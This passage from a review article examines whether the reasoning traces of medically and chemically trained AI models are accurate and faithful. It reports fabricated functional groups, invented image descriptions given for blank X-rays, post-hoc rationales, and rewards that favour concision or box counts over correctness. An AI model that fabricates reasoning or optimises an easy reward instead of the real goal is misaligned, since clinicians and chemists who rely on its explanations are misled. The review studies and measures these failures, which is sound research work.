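| Clarity and concision | 152 | 100% |
| Organization and logic | 72 | 97.2% |

On clinical accuracy, ClinRM did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but if the clinicians were right, it picked the wrong response in 58 of 205 pairs. This figure excludes the other 316 pairs, including those where the clinicians saw a clinical difference and ClinRM detected none.

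The perfect score for concision may overstate how well the reward model judges it. If the trained model's response was nearly always the more concise of the two, a grader could match the clinicians by recognizing that model's style. During training, ClinRM had to rank several responses from the same model, which is harder.

The gap still affects what the model learns. The researchers gave clinical accuracy up to 10 points so that it would outweigh style, but each clinical item is worth only 2 points, the same as the difference between the lowest (−1) and highest (+1) scores for concision. A response with a sound treatment plan and rambling prose earns 2 − 1 = 1 point on those two items, and one with a faulty plan and concise prose earns 0 + 1 = 1. If their other scores are equal, GRPO gives both responses the same advantage.

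ClinRM's errors further favour style over clinical accuracy. As a rough illustration, suppose it ranks two responses correctly on clinical accuracy 72% of the time and reverses them otherwise. An improvement in accuracy worth 2 points then earns about 0.9 on average (0.72 × 2 − 0.28 × 2), while tightening the prose, which a model can do without learning any psychiatry, earns the full 2.

Other work suggests that this risk is real. In *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when training adds several rewards together and one is much easier to earn, the model often concentrates on that one, however the rewards are weighted. They showed this on mathematics problems, with one reward for accuracy and another for keeping the response short. They favour giving the easy reward only once the hard one has passed a threshold. In ClinMPO, the model would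 then earn no points for concision until its clinical score was high enough.

Training probably favored concision most, though the review doesn't measure this directly. It also favored other qualities, since clinical scores rose too, including in cases where the model's answer stayed wrong.

### A comparison with the wrong model

The main limit of the review is that the clinicians compared the trained model only with the base model, so their ratings can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the rubric reward. Any of these could have improved the reasoning. Fine-tuning is a strong candidate because the training questions came with written explanations for the model to imitate.

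The researchers had a better comparison available. At every size, they had also trained a model with the same fine-tuning and the same GRPO procedure but an answer-only reward. They compared its accuracy with ClinMPO's, though the clinicians did not read its reasoning. These are the correct answers out of 1,737:

| Parameters | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then answer-only GRPO | Fine-tuned, then ClinMPO |
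|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 418 | 408 | 414 | 422 |
| 1.7 billion | 431 | 455 | 449 | 466 |
| 4 billion | 430 | 488 | 497 | 528 |
| 8 billion | 491 | 533 | 539 | 562 |

For the largest model, ClinMPO added 71 correct answers to the base model's total. Fine-tuning alone had added 42, and answer-only GRPO raised the gain to 48. The rubric reward therefore accounts for at most 23 of the 71, a difference of 1.3 percentage points that could easily be chance. ClinMPO also beat answer-only GRPO at all four model sizes, which is more convincing. The easy training questions, which produced many ties, may have held the answer-only models back.

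If fine-tuning contributed as large a share of the improvement in reasoning as it did in accuracy, it produced most of what the clinicians noticed. But the rubric reward acts on the reasoning directly, so its share of that improvement could be much larger. Three clinicians could test this by reading the answer-only model's responses to the same 521 questions.

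## Chest X-ray physicians judge reasoning about images

A reader can catch an invented test result in an exam question by rereading the case, but checking reasoning about an X-ray also requires interpreting the image. In *A Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation with Grounded Reasoning*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked four chest X-ray physicians to judge the reasoning of DeepMedix-R1, a vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text) that answers questions about chest X-rays and drafts reports on them. Its reasoning traces identify parts of the image by coordinates such as [0, 350, 200, 510], which give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box in an image 512 units wide and high.

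### A reward for boxes

Lin and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model from Alibaba, and trained it in three stages.

1. They fine-tuned it on 351,488 examples of reports, questions and answers, and called the result DeepMedix.
2. They fine-tuned it again on 3,941 reasoning traces with boxes. GPT-4.1 had written these after seeing the correct answers, so they were post-hoc rationales. A larger Qwen model filtered out the clearly unreasonable ones.
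3. They ran GRPO on 6,600 examples, with five responses to each, which produced DeepMedix-R1.

The reward in the third stage was

reward = 0.9 × answer score + 0.1 × format score + box score

The answer score is 1.5 for a correct answer to a closed question, such as a yes-or-no question. A drafted report gets part of that, depending on how many words and phrases it shares with the radiologist's report. The format score is 1 or 0. The box score adds 0.05 for each set of coordinates in the trace and subtracts 0.2 if any lie outside the image. The published formula takes the larger of this sum and 0.15, which would make 0.15 the minimum and cancel the penalty. Lin and colleagues probably meant the smaller, which would make 0.15 the maximum box score, and the calculations below assume this.

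The box score is a reasoning reward because it depends on what the trace contains, but it is a very limited one. It counts boxes and checks that they fit inside the image. It doesn't check that they contain the finding, so a box around a healthy rib scores as high as a box around a tumour.

GRPO can magnify the effect of a 0.15 bonus, even though a correct answer earns 1.35. Suppose all five responses to a question are correct and well formatted, and contain 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 boxes. Their rewards differ only in the box scores of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The advantages are therefore +0.75 for each response with three boxes, −0.5 for the one with two and −1.75 for the one with one box. So on questions the model already answers correctly, the number of boxes can be the only thing it learns from.

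Some boxes in the printed examples follow the rule but get little else right. Asked about a lesion in the left lung, the model correctly wrote that this lung is on the right side of the image, since X-rays are displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer, but it then gave a box covering the left half of the image. In another trace, it called the ribs intact and gave a box covering about three quarters of the image, but the radiologist's report lists several old rib fractures.

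These X-rays come with radiologists' reports, which made a stricter check possible. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) extracts chains of reasoning from such reports and scores a model's reasoning on whether it is correct, covers the clinical findings and includes only relevant steps.

### The physicians' ratings

Lin and colleagues drew 210 random examples from their test collection. Two groups of physicians each judged all 210, comparing DeepMedix-R1's reasoning with that of the original Qwen model, which was prompted to reason before answering. They marked whether each step was relevant and true of the image, as two separate judgments, and whether each reasoning trace was complete. Then they chose the better trace, once for its detailed description of the image and once overall.

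| | Qwen, group 1 | Qwen, group 2 | Qwen, average | DeepMedix-R1, group 1 | DeepMedix-R1, group 2 | DeepMedix-R1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant steps | 93.1% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Correct steps | 76.2% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 70.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| Complete traces | 62.2% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| Preferred for image description | 19.0% | 26.8% | 22.9% | 81.0% | 73.2% | 77.1% |
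| Preferred overall | 26.2% | 25.5% | 25.8% | 73.8% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

The physicians judged about one step in four wrong for both models. The average share of correct steps was almost identical (0.7531 for Qwen and 0.7503 for DeepMedix-R1), but the two groups of physicians disagreed. The first group found Qwen's steps correct more often, by six points, and the second group favored DeepMedix-R1 by almost as much. The review therefore gives no clear evidence that training made the steps more or less accurate. The groups also had very different standards for completeness, and most of DeepMedix-R1's advantage in completeness comes from the first group.

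*CheXthought* (2026) collected reasoning from 501 radiologists in 71 countries on 50,312 chest X-rays. The radiologists' reasoning was significantly more accurate than that of leading vision-language models, and more precisely tied to locations in the image.

### Preference without greater accuracy

Physicians can reasonably prefer one trace to another even when both have the same share of correct steps. If three quarters of the steps are correct, an eight-step trace contains six true observations and two false ones, while a four-step trace contains three true observations and one false one. A physician looking at the X-ray can discard the false ones, and so may find the longer trace more useful. The share of correct steps also counts all errors equally, although misjudging a catheter's position matters more than misjudging a rib.

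The physicians' instructions also explain part of the gap. Physicians were told to base their overall choice on how professional the reasoning was and how far it led to the correct answer, and the form showed them the correct answer and each model's answer. DeepMedix-R1 was right far more often, scoring 72% and 66% on the two collections of questions in the test set, compared with 38% and 32% for Qwen with the reasoning prompt.

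A rough calculation shows how much answer accuracy alone could affect the physicians' preferences. If the two models' accuracies are 69% and 35%, the averages of those scores, and their errors are independent, only DeepMedix-R1 is right on about 45% of questions and only Qwen on 11%. Physicians who always preferred the trace with the right answer, and chose at random when both models were right or both wrong, would prefer DeepMedix-R1 67% of the time without reading the reasoning. The observed figure was 74%, but the review also included drafted reports, which this calculation leaves out.

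The physicians' other choice, about describing the image, favoured traces with fine-grained descriptions. DeepMedix-R1 had learned to write such traces in its second and third stages of training, and its lead was slightly larger on this choice.

The two groups also agreed less about individual cases than their matching totals suggest. Lin and colleagues report the groups' agreement on the overall choice as 0.71, apparently the share of cases in which both chose the same model. If each group had picked DeepMedix-R1 at random 74% of the time, they would have agreed in 62% of cases. Correcting for chance, as in the ClinMPO review, lowers the 0.71 to about 0.24, well below that review's 0.63 to 0.91.

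Lin and colleagues read the results more favourably. They conclude that the general model leaves out key steps, and that DeepMedix-R1's reasoning is easier to interpret, more clinically plausible and more likely to be accepted by doctors. Much of this is fair, since both groups found DeepMedix-R1's traces more complete and preferred them by a wide margin, and a box shows a physician where to look, which makes a false claim easier to catch. However, Lin and colleagues describe its correctness as significantly higher than the general model's, which their own averages contradict. They consider one wrong step in four too many for clinical use.

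As with ClinMPO, the physicians compared the trained model only with the original model, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A comparison with the model after the second stage, which had already learned to reason with boxes, would have isolated that effect.

Other radiologists have found such traces useful. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a smaller model that was also trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with rewards for identifying abnormalities. In a study with expert radiologists, its full traces increased their confidence and helped them finalize reports faster. The paper also claims that the traces reveal why the model reached a conclusion, but greater confidence and speed can't establish that the traces are causally faithful.

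### Replacing the image

One of DeepMedix-R1's printed responses shows why the claim needs a separate test. Asked whether an X-ray showed pleural thickening, a thickening of the membrane around the lungs, the model examined five regions, found them all normal and concluded that there was no evidence of thickening. It then answered "yes", which was correct. In training, this response would have earned the highest possible reward for such a question: 1.35 for the answer, 0.1 for the format and 0.15 for its boxes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to answer "yes" too often when asked whether a disease is present. That tendency explains the answer better than anything in the trace.

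Here the contradiction reveals the problem. If the trace had described a thickened membrane, a physician would have judged that it was true and supported the answer, yet the model might still have said "yes" by default, without using the image. An experimenter can check this by removing or replacing the X-ray and asking the question again. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines a model as relying on the image only if its answer changes when the image is missing or carries no information.

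Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the test to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that Lin and colleagues started from. One was the original, and another research group had trained the other two by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, one on about 23,000 medical questions without images and one on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four collections covering radiology, pathology and other medical images. It answered every question three times, once with the right image, once with a plain grey one, and once with a random image from the same collection. Zafar and colleagues turned off random sampling, so a changed answer must come from the changed image.

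Their main measures are

- visual reliance = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the swapped image
- image sensitivity = share of answers that change when the image is swapped
- unchanged answers after a visual claim = among responses that describe a visual finding, the share whose answer stays the same after the swap

The researchers detected visual claims by looking for wording such as "visible", "left" or "irregular" that added information beyond the question. This method doesn't establish whether a claim is true, so a visual claim with an unchanged answer, which they call "hallucinated visual reasoning", may still describe the image accurately.

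| | Original | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Unchanged answers among these | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

The version trained on images described visual findings in 280 of its 400 responses, and in 172 of those it gave the same answer when shown a different image. (The 60.9% in the table is the average of the four collections' rates.) When the image was swapped, this version lost the right answer on 23.2% of questions and kept it on 35.6%. It therefore kept about 61% of its correct answers, compared with 53% for the original model.

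Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves accuracy but weakens the use of images. Their best evidence is the drop in image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%, since chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large in 400 questions. The rise from 54.5% to 60.9% is weaker evidence, because it rests on fewer than 300 responses from each version and the version trained on text shows no rise. Most of the problem existed before any medical training.

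Results on VQA-RAD, a collection of radiology questions, even suggest the opposite. Training on images lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised visual reliance from 9 to 17 points. So the model changed its answer less often, but having the right image helped its accuracy more. Zafar and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shortcuts from the text, but a shortcut that uses only the text would give the same answer with either image, so it couldn't widen the gap in accuracy. The original model may instead have been more erratic, changing many answers for no good reason.

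### A liver in a chest X-ray

One question from Zafar and colleagues asks whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan is normal. Both trained versions wrote that they needed to assess the liver's size, shape and density, then concluded that it appeared normal. The researchers then replaced the scan with a chest X-ray.

The version trained on images wrote that a chest X-ray is not suitable for evaluating the liver and that whether the liver was normal could not be determined from it. The version trained on text wrote much the same about chest X-rays, but then described a liver of normal size and shape, with the diaphragm in a normal position, and again concluded that the liver was normal.

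A radiologist who read only the first responses, with the CT scan at hand, could have found both versions' reasoning true and sufficient for the answer. The difference between them appears only after the swap. The example also shows how little can be concluded about a model from one case, because the version trained on images did better here but changed its answers less often on average than the other version.

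### What an unchanged answer proves

If a model gives the same answer for two images, it did not need whatever differs between them to reach that answer. For example, if the answer stays the same when the left lung is clear, a trace that mentions an opacity in that lung does not explain the answer.

The swapped image may call for the same answer as the original. If the question is whether there is a fracture, and neither patient has one, the correct answer is "no" both times. With yes-or-no questions and random swaps this must happen often, so even an ideal model would score well above zero on the 60.9% measure. Zafar and colleagues don't correct for this. Comparisons between the three versions are more reliable than the figure itself, because all three saw the same swapped images. A better experiment would use replacement images of the same kind that have a different correct answer.

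A model may also have used the right image when it had one and relied on the wording of the question when it didn't, which is especially likely with blank images. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four general models 60 questions from Italian medical exams, first with the proper images and then with blank ones. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o. The small drops show that the models could often answer from the text, or perhaps from memory of the questions, but not that they ignored the images they were given. GPT-4o's large drop partly reflects caution, because it came mostly from refusing to answer without an image.

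The traces from the blank-image test reveal a more serious problem than the scores do. In one question, GPT-5-mini had to identify round opacities on a chest X-ray. They were ECG electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image instead of the X-ray, the model still described the opacities as regularly distributed and outside the lung, and chose the correct answer. It fabricated this description, but no reader could have told from the text alone because the description matches the real X-ray.

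Even then, the written reasoning may have influenced the answer. A model could invent a finding from the wording of the question and then base its answer on that finding. Replacing the image only tests whether the image affects the answer. To test whether the written reasoning affects it, the experimenter has to edit the reasoning, as others have done with text-only medical models.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, follow edited reasoning when answering questions from VQA-RAD. They had another model change one clinical detail in each reasoning trace, such as the presence or side of a finding, and checked whether the answer changed to match. LLaVA-Med followed the edited text in 33.3% of cases when it appeared in the prompt, labelled as evidence, and in 73.5% when it was inserted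 as the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. An experimenter using only the first method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning.

Both models followed the edited text more often without the image, by 2 points for LLaVA-Med and 12 for MedGemma. When the edits were inserted as the models' own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of those that changed whether a finding was present, but only 17% of those that switched a finding between left and right. For MedGemma, the figures were 74% and 47%.

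## Chemists and a structure checker examine ether0 and Chem-R

A program can check some of the statements in a chemistry model's reasoning, which is rarely possible in medicine. For example, if a model writes that a molecule contains an acid group, a program can look for that group in the molecule's structure. In 2025, chemists read samples of reasoning from two chemistry models, ether0 and Chem-R. In 2026, researchers used a program to check thousands of traces from each model.

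### ether0's invented words

ether0 comes from FutureHouse, a San Francisco organization that builds AI for scientific research. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they made it from Mistral-Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters, using 640,730 chemistry problems. The answer to every problem is a molecule or a reaction. The model might have to make a compound more soluble, for example, or predict what a reaction will produce. Training had four stages.

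1. They fine-tuned the model on 14,021 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which another model had shortened.
2. They trained seven specialist copies by GRPO, each on one task or a few related ones.
3. They collected the specialists' correct responses and fine-tuned a single model on them.
4. They trained that model by GRPO on all the tasks together.

R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks, so Narayanan and colleagues kept traces that ended in wrong answers. FutureHouse's model card, *ether0*, describes them as "mostly incorrect reasoning traces". The developers wanted the model to learn to reason before answering, and left accuracy to the later stages. The reward in those stages depended on the format and the answer. A late bonus for molecules without undesirable features, such as peroxides, depended only on the answer.

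Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), who released ether0, report that some chemists found the model's reasoning helpful or interesting, while others found it "too alien to be useful". They don't give numbers for either group. They add that the model's reasoning grew more alien the longer they trained it. The model mixed languages, left out parts of molecules and drifted into tangents. Around step 50 of one run, it coined the word "reductamol", which it then used often.

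Narayanan and colleagues found a similar decline when they had an LLM judge grade the traces as great, alright or bad at different points in training. Nearly all were great after the first stage. Quality fell during the second, most of all in naming compounds, changing solubility and retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to its starting materials). Removing the bad traces before the third stage raised accuracy by a few percentage points and produced reasoning that human reviewers preferred. The judge had filtered out traces containing Arabic characters. As a side effect, the model began using Cyrillic ones in the fourth stage, so the researchers added a rule that caught other scripts.

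This decline was in how readable and relevant the traces were. The judge was instructed not to analyse the accuracy of scientific claims, so its grades can't show whether the chemistry became less accurate. A strangely worded trace can still contain correct chemistry. In one printed trace, ether0 had to work out the structure of azaleatin, a natural compound whose name it apparently hadn't learned. It called the compound "quercetin-C", an invented name for a real structure, quercetin with an extra methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens). Its argument was sound, and it got the structure right where OpenAI's o3, R1 and two other general models failed.

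Five experts also assessed ether0's traces, 15 each. Four had doctorates in chemistry or chemical engineering, and the fifth was working towards one. They rated how far they agreed with three statements:

- the trace contains no contrived or performative reasoning
- the model reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps
- the trace shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking

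Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is generally coherent and proceeds logically to the answer. None of the rubric's statements covers whether the chemistry is correct. The rubric labels the second statement "faithful", but a reader can judge only whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether it produced it.

A training experiment gives better evidence on whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. The researchers trained a second version of the model on the same correct responses with the reasoning deleted. The version that reasoned was more accurate on most tasks. It was markedly better at designing molecules to fit a formula, but showed no clear benefit in changing solubility or completing a partial structure. So the trace contributed to the answer on some tasks, though the comparison can't show which part of it did.

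### Chem-R and its favourable reviewers

Chem-R is a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and its reasoning is much tidier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Chem-R*, 2025) trained it in three phases, starting from Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta.

1. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers without any reasoning, including the names and structures of about 920,000 molecules.
2. They fine-tuned it on reasoning traces written by a larger Llama model.
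3. They trained it by GRPO with a reward for the answer alone, giving more practice to tasks on which it was weak.

For the second phase, the larger model received the correct answer to each question, usually with a list of the functional groups in the molecule. A functional group is a cluster of atoms, such as an acid or alcohol group, that largely determines how a molecule behaves. The model was prompted to write as if it were deducing the answer from scratch and never to mention having received it. The traces were therefore post-hoc rationales by design, like the ones used to train DeepMedix-R1 to reason about X-rays.

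Wang and colleagues then tested whether each trace supported its answer. They deleted the answer, had the model produce a new one from the reasoning alone, and kept the trace only if the two matched. This removes reasoning that leads to a different answer but not false statements, because a trace that mentions a group the molecule lacks will pass if it still leads to the right answer.

Chemists with PhDs rated 50 randomly chosen responses from Chem-R and three other models on six scales, each with a maximum of 5. They did not know which model had written each response.

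| Model | Chemical soundness | Logic | Completeness | Justification of the answer | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| ether0 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 1.85 |

Chem-R came first on all six, with a large lead on chemical soundness. On that scale, 5 means flawless chemistry and 4 means a minor, inconsequential inaccuracy. If the chemists gave whole numbers, an average of 4.75 means they found at least three quarters of the traces flawless.

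Wang and colleagues don't state how many chemists took part, how well they agreed, or whether the 50 responses were for each model or for all four together. The justification score depends partly on accuracy, since its two highest ratings require a correct conclusion. Chem-R was far more accurate than Gemini on nearly every task compared, so its lead of 0.18 in justification is smaller than one might expect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the blinding: Chem-R had learned to write to a fixed template, so its traces looked different from the others even without a label.

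ether0's score of 2.15 for soundness is close to the rubric's description of a significant misunderstanding of core concepts. It is hard to square with the coherent reasoning that FutureHouse's experts saw. The choice of tasks may explain much of the gap. Chem-R's test set includes predicting whether a reaction has a high yield and describing a molecule in words, but ether0 learned only to answer with molecules and reactions. It got 3% of the yield questions right. If the chemists' sample included such questions, they were partly grading ether0 on work it had never been trained to do.

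### How a program checks a functional group

In July 2026, Li and colleagues published an audit of chemistry models in which they ran reasoning traces from ether0 and Chem-R through a structure checker. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Chem-R, so they were partly auditing their own model.

The checker relies on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Aspirin, for example, is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each letter is an atom, and the notation leaves out most hydrogens. An equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two 1s mark atoms that join to close a ring. The lower-case letters show that the ring is aromatic, as in benzene. The `C(=O)O` at the end is a carboxylic acid, while the one near the start is an ester because its second oxygen is bonded to another carbon. A trace could correctly call aspirin an ester but not an amine,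 because amines contain nitrogen and the string has no `N`.

Software can make such comparisons without a chemist or an LLM judge. The checker used by Li and colleagues works in four steps.

1. It separates the trace from the final answer.
2. It searches the trace for the names of functional groups and ring systems, using a library of terms and synonyms.
3. It looks for each named group in the structures that matter for the task.
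4. If the group is in none of them, it counts the claim as a fabrication.

In the caption-to-molecule task, the model reads a description of a molecule and must write its SMILES. The checker accepts a group if it appears in the description, the model's answer or the correct molecule.

In one printed example from this task, Chem-R's reasoning mentions nitrogen atoms, but its answer is the correct molecule, which has no nitrogen. The checker records a fabricated claim because the word "nitrogen" appears in the trace, while the description, the answer and the correct molecule contain none. An answer-only reward would have given this response full credit. The false statement also can't justify the answer, because following it would have put a nitrogen atom in the molecule.

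The rule is lenient when the model gives a wrong molecule but describes it accurately. The trace counts as clean because every group it names is in the answer. A clean trace agrees with at least one relevant source, but it may still be wrong about the molecule in question.

To test whether the checker reads traces correctly, one of the researchers, who has expertise in chemistry, examined 257 of the claims it had extracted, without seeing which model had written them or how the checker had judged them. The researcher confirmed 249 (96.9%). Even if the other 3% had all counted as fabrications, they would not account for rates of 20% or more. But only one person did the validation, and nobody counted the claims the checker had missed, so its recall (the share of all such claims that it detects) is unknown.

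The checker also covers only one kind of statement, so it can't be used to check an argument about why a reaction happens or which bond breaks. In *From Answers to States*, a different team (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading general models with rules that cover more kinds of step. The models had to fill in a template with intermediate results such as the number of rings, the type of reaction or the site of a change, and software checked each entry. In one case Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product of a reaction but named the wrong reaction type, an error that a search for functional groups alone could miss.

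Models sometimes gave right answers far more often than correct steps. Asked whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time, but only 23.3% of its responses passed every check that software could make without a reference solution. At least 67% of its responses combined a right answer with a failed step. The standard is strict, since one wrong entry fails the whole response and the template requires details that models might not have mentioned in their own reasoning. Some of the other checks compare entries with reference solutions that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from the known answers, so a model could fail them by giving a reaction a different but defensible label.

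### Right molecules, wrong groups

Chem-R answered all 3,300 caption-to-molecule questions in the test set. It gave exactly the right molecule 41% of the time, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabrication. Li and colleagues report how many of the right answers had traces with and without fabrications, and subtracting those figures from the totals gives the same breakdown for the wrong answers.

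| | No fabrication detected | At least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| **Right molecule** | 28% | 13% |
| **Wrong molecule** | 37% | 22% |

About 32% of the right answers (13 out of 41) contained a fabricated claim, compared with about 37% of the wrong answers (22 out of 59). The correctness of an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether its reasoning was true.

Li and colleagues score each trace by multiplying the share of its claims that are fabricated by 75 on this task, then adding a penalty if the class of molecule is invented. A trace with one fabricated claim in five would score 15 before any penalty. Traces averaged 6.4 when the answer was right and 6.8 when it was wrong, and the correlation between score and correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value.

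The checker probably understates the difference in fabrication between right and wrong answers, because it is more lenient with wrong ones. When the answer is right, the model's molecule and the correct molecule are the same, so a claim has to match that one structure or the description. When the answer is wrong, the two molecules differ, and a claim that matches either one passes. With an equally strict test, wrong answers might have shown noticeably more fabrication. This leniency doesn't affect the 31% for right answers.

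That figure also fits poorly with the chemists' finding that at least three quarters of the traces were flawless. The two samples may differ, because the chemists' 50 responses could have come from any of Chem-R's tasks. But fabrication also occurred on other tasks, and Chem-R's average score was higher on retrosynthesis, at 15.1. A reader could also easily miss a false group in a long SMILES string, or notice it and judge it too minor to matter.

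Some of the fabrications in retrosynthesis may be false alarms. On caption-to-molecule, the checker ignores groups that a trace mentions only as the source of a transformation, but Li and colleagues turned this filter off for other tasks. A trace could name groups that appear in neither the product nor the final answer because it considered one set of starting materials and rejected it for another, which a chemist would call ordinary planning.

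The full audit covered twelve kinds of task and 16,107 responses from each model. Besides Chem-R and ether0, it included the chemistry model ChemDFM-R and a general model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All four fabricated claims, and even the best fabricated about one in seven. The chemistry models did better than the general one. Consistency across repeated answers to the same question did not explain the differences between models. The model with the longest reasoning traces fabricated most, but retraining Chem-R later cut its fabrications sharply without shortening its reasoning.

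### Reinforcement learning left the rate unchanged

Li and colleagues had access to Chem-R at several points in its training, so they could see when fabrication arose. They gave each version the same questions and calculated the share of claimed groups that were fabricated.

| Version | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 34.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.1% |
| After answer-only GRPO (the released Chem-R) | 22.6% |
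| After further GRPO with a reward for clean traces | 4.3% |

The original model had the highest rate, so chemistry training didn't create the problem. Fine-tuning cut the rate by about a third. Answer-only reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate, although Wang and colleagues report that this training raised the share of right answers from 35% to 42% on caption-to-molecule and from 28% to 39% on retrosynthesis.

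The theorem of Wen and colleagues suggests why. Answer-only training favours sound reasoning to the extent that it leads to the right answer more often. On caption-to-molecule, the released Chem-R was right in 43% of responses with clean traces (28 of 65) and 37% of those with a fabrication (13 of 35). If every question had these rates, the formula would give responses with clean traces an average advantage of about +0.04 and those with a fabrication about −0.08, so training would favour clean traces only weakly. This estimate is rough because the theorem compares responses to the same question and the rates come from the end of training.

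The result comes from one model and one kind of claim. Comparisons of training methods in medicine don't all point the same way.

### Changing the trace to see what matters

If a model can invent a functional group and still produce the right molecule, its answer presumably doesn't depend on its claim about that group. Li and colleagues checked this with perturbation tests.

In the first test, they took clean traces from the caption-to-molecule task and replaced one correctly named group with a wrong one. They measured the probability the model assigned to each word piece of the original right answer. For Chem-R, the average log-probability per piece fell by 0.0007, compared with 0.20 when they made the same replacement in the question. For an answer of 30 pieces, the change in the trace would leave about 98% of the answer's original probability, and the change in the question about 0.25%.

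In the second test, they let the model write a new answer after each change. They used only responses that were originally correct and counted how many became wrong.

| Chem-R responses tested | Change | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,950, from three tasks | Group names in the trace replaced by synonyms | 2.3% |
| The same | All group names in the trace replaced by wrong ones | 7% |
| The same | Whole trace replaced by one about another molecule | about 30% |
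| 669 that allowed both changes | Wrong group names in the trace | 5.1% |
| The same 669 | Wrong group name in the question | 41.3% |

The contrast in the last two rows is the most convincing because both changes were made to the same responses. Naming the wrong groups in Chem-R's reasoning made 34 of its 669 right answers wrong, while naming them in the question made 276 wrong. Across the three models tested this way, changing the reasoning made 1% to 11% of right answers wrong, and changing the question made 16% to 78% wrong.

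One possible explanation is that the group names in the trace merely repeat the question, so when a name in the trace is false, the model can still use the correct one in the question. Li and colleagues therefore separated names that repeated the question from names the model had inferred. Changing either kind had very little effect on the probability of the right answer.

Li and colleagues describe the 7% as close to the 2.3% for synonyms, but it is three times as high, and with nearly 5,000 responses the difference is unlikely to be chance. A few of Chem-R's answers did depend on the groups it named. In the great majority of cases, the model would still have given the right molecule if a chemist had replaced every group name with a false one.

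The 30% in the third row is much higher than 7%, so something in the trace besides the group names must affect the answer. But about 70% of the right answers stayed right even when Chem-R's reasoning was about a different molecule.

Chem-R's training results also suggest that it can often do without reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested versions of the model that had skipped some training phases. After only the first phase, which contained no reasoning, the model correctly answered 43% of the caption-to-molecule questions, which ask for a molecule that fits a description. Accuracy fell to 35% after the second phase, in which the model learned to write reasoning traces, and returned to 42% after GRPO. Reaction prediction also fell, from 83% to 69%, and then recovered to 82%, although this test had only 100 questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that all three phases are essential. The results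 for selecting reagents support this, since the full model scored 69% and the version without the second phase scored 59%, but on caption-to-molecule questions the model did equally well without any training in reasoning.

### Drafts as a scratchpad

Besides sentences about functional groups, Chem-R's traces often contain pieces of SMILES, such as a ring or a side chain that later appears in the answer. Li and colleagues suspected that these drafts helped the model reach its answers, so they ran a third test on correct answers whose traces contained such a draft. They left the prose unchanged and replaced the draft with a valid SMILES string for a different structure.

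Replacing the draft with a wrong structure made 11.4% of Chem-R's answers wrong, twice the 5.7% for wrong group names in the same responses. Replacing the draft with a blank placeholder did less harm, so the wrong structure led the model towards wrong answers as well as removing useful text.

Copying a whole answer from the trace into the final answer can't explain this effect. Li and colleagues checked this by keeping only the traces with partial structures, which made up 77% of those with drafts. Wrong drafts made 11.5% of these answers wrong, almost the same share as before.

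They conclude that the model uses the trace as a scratchpad, recording fragments that help it assemble the answer, much as a person doing long division writes down intermediate figures. The sentences around the fragments look like an explanation, but many are false and the answer rarely depends on them. On this account, the trace is neither a faithful explanation nor purely a post-hoc rationale.

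The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Almost 89% of Chem-R's answers stayed the same despite a wrong draft, and the question affected the answers far more than anything in the trace did. The drafts help with some answers, but Li and colleagues call the input the primary source.

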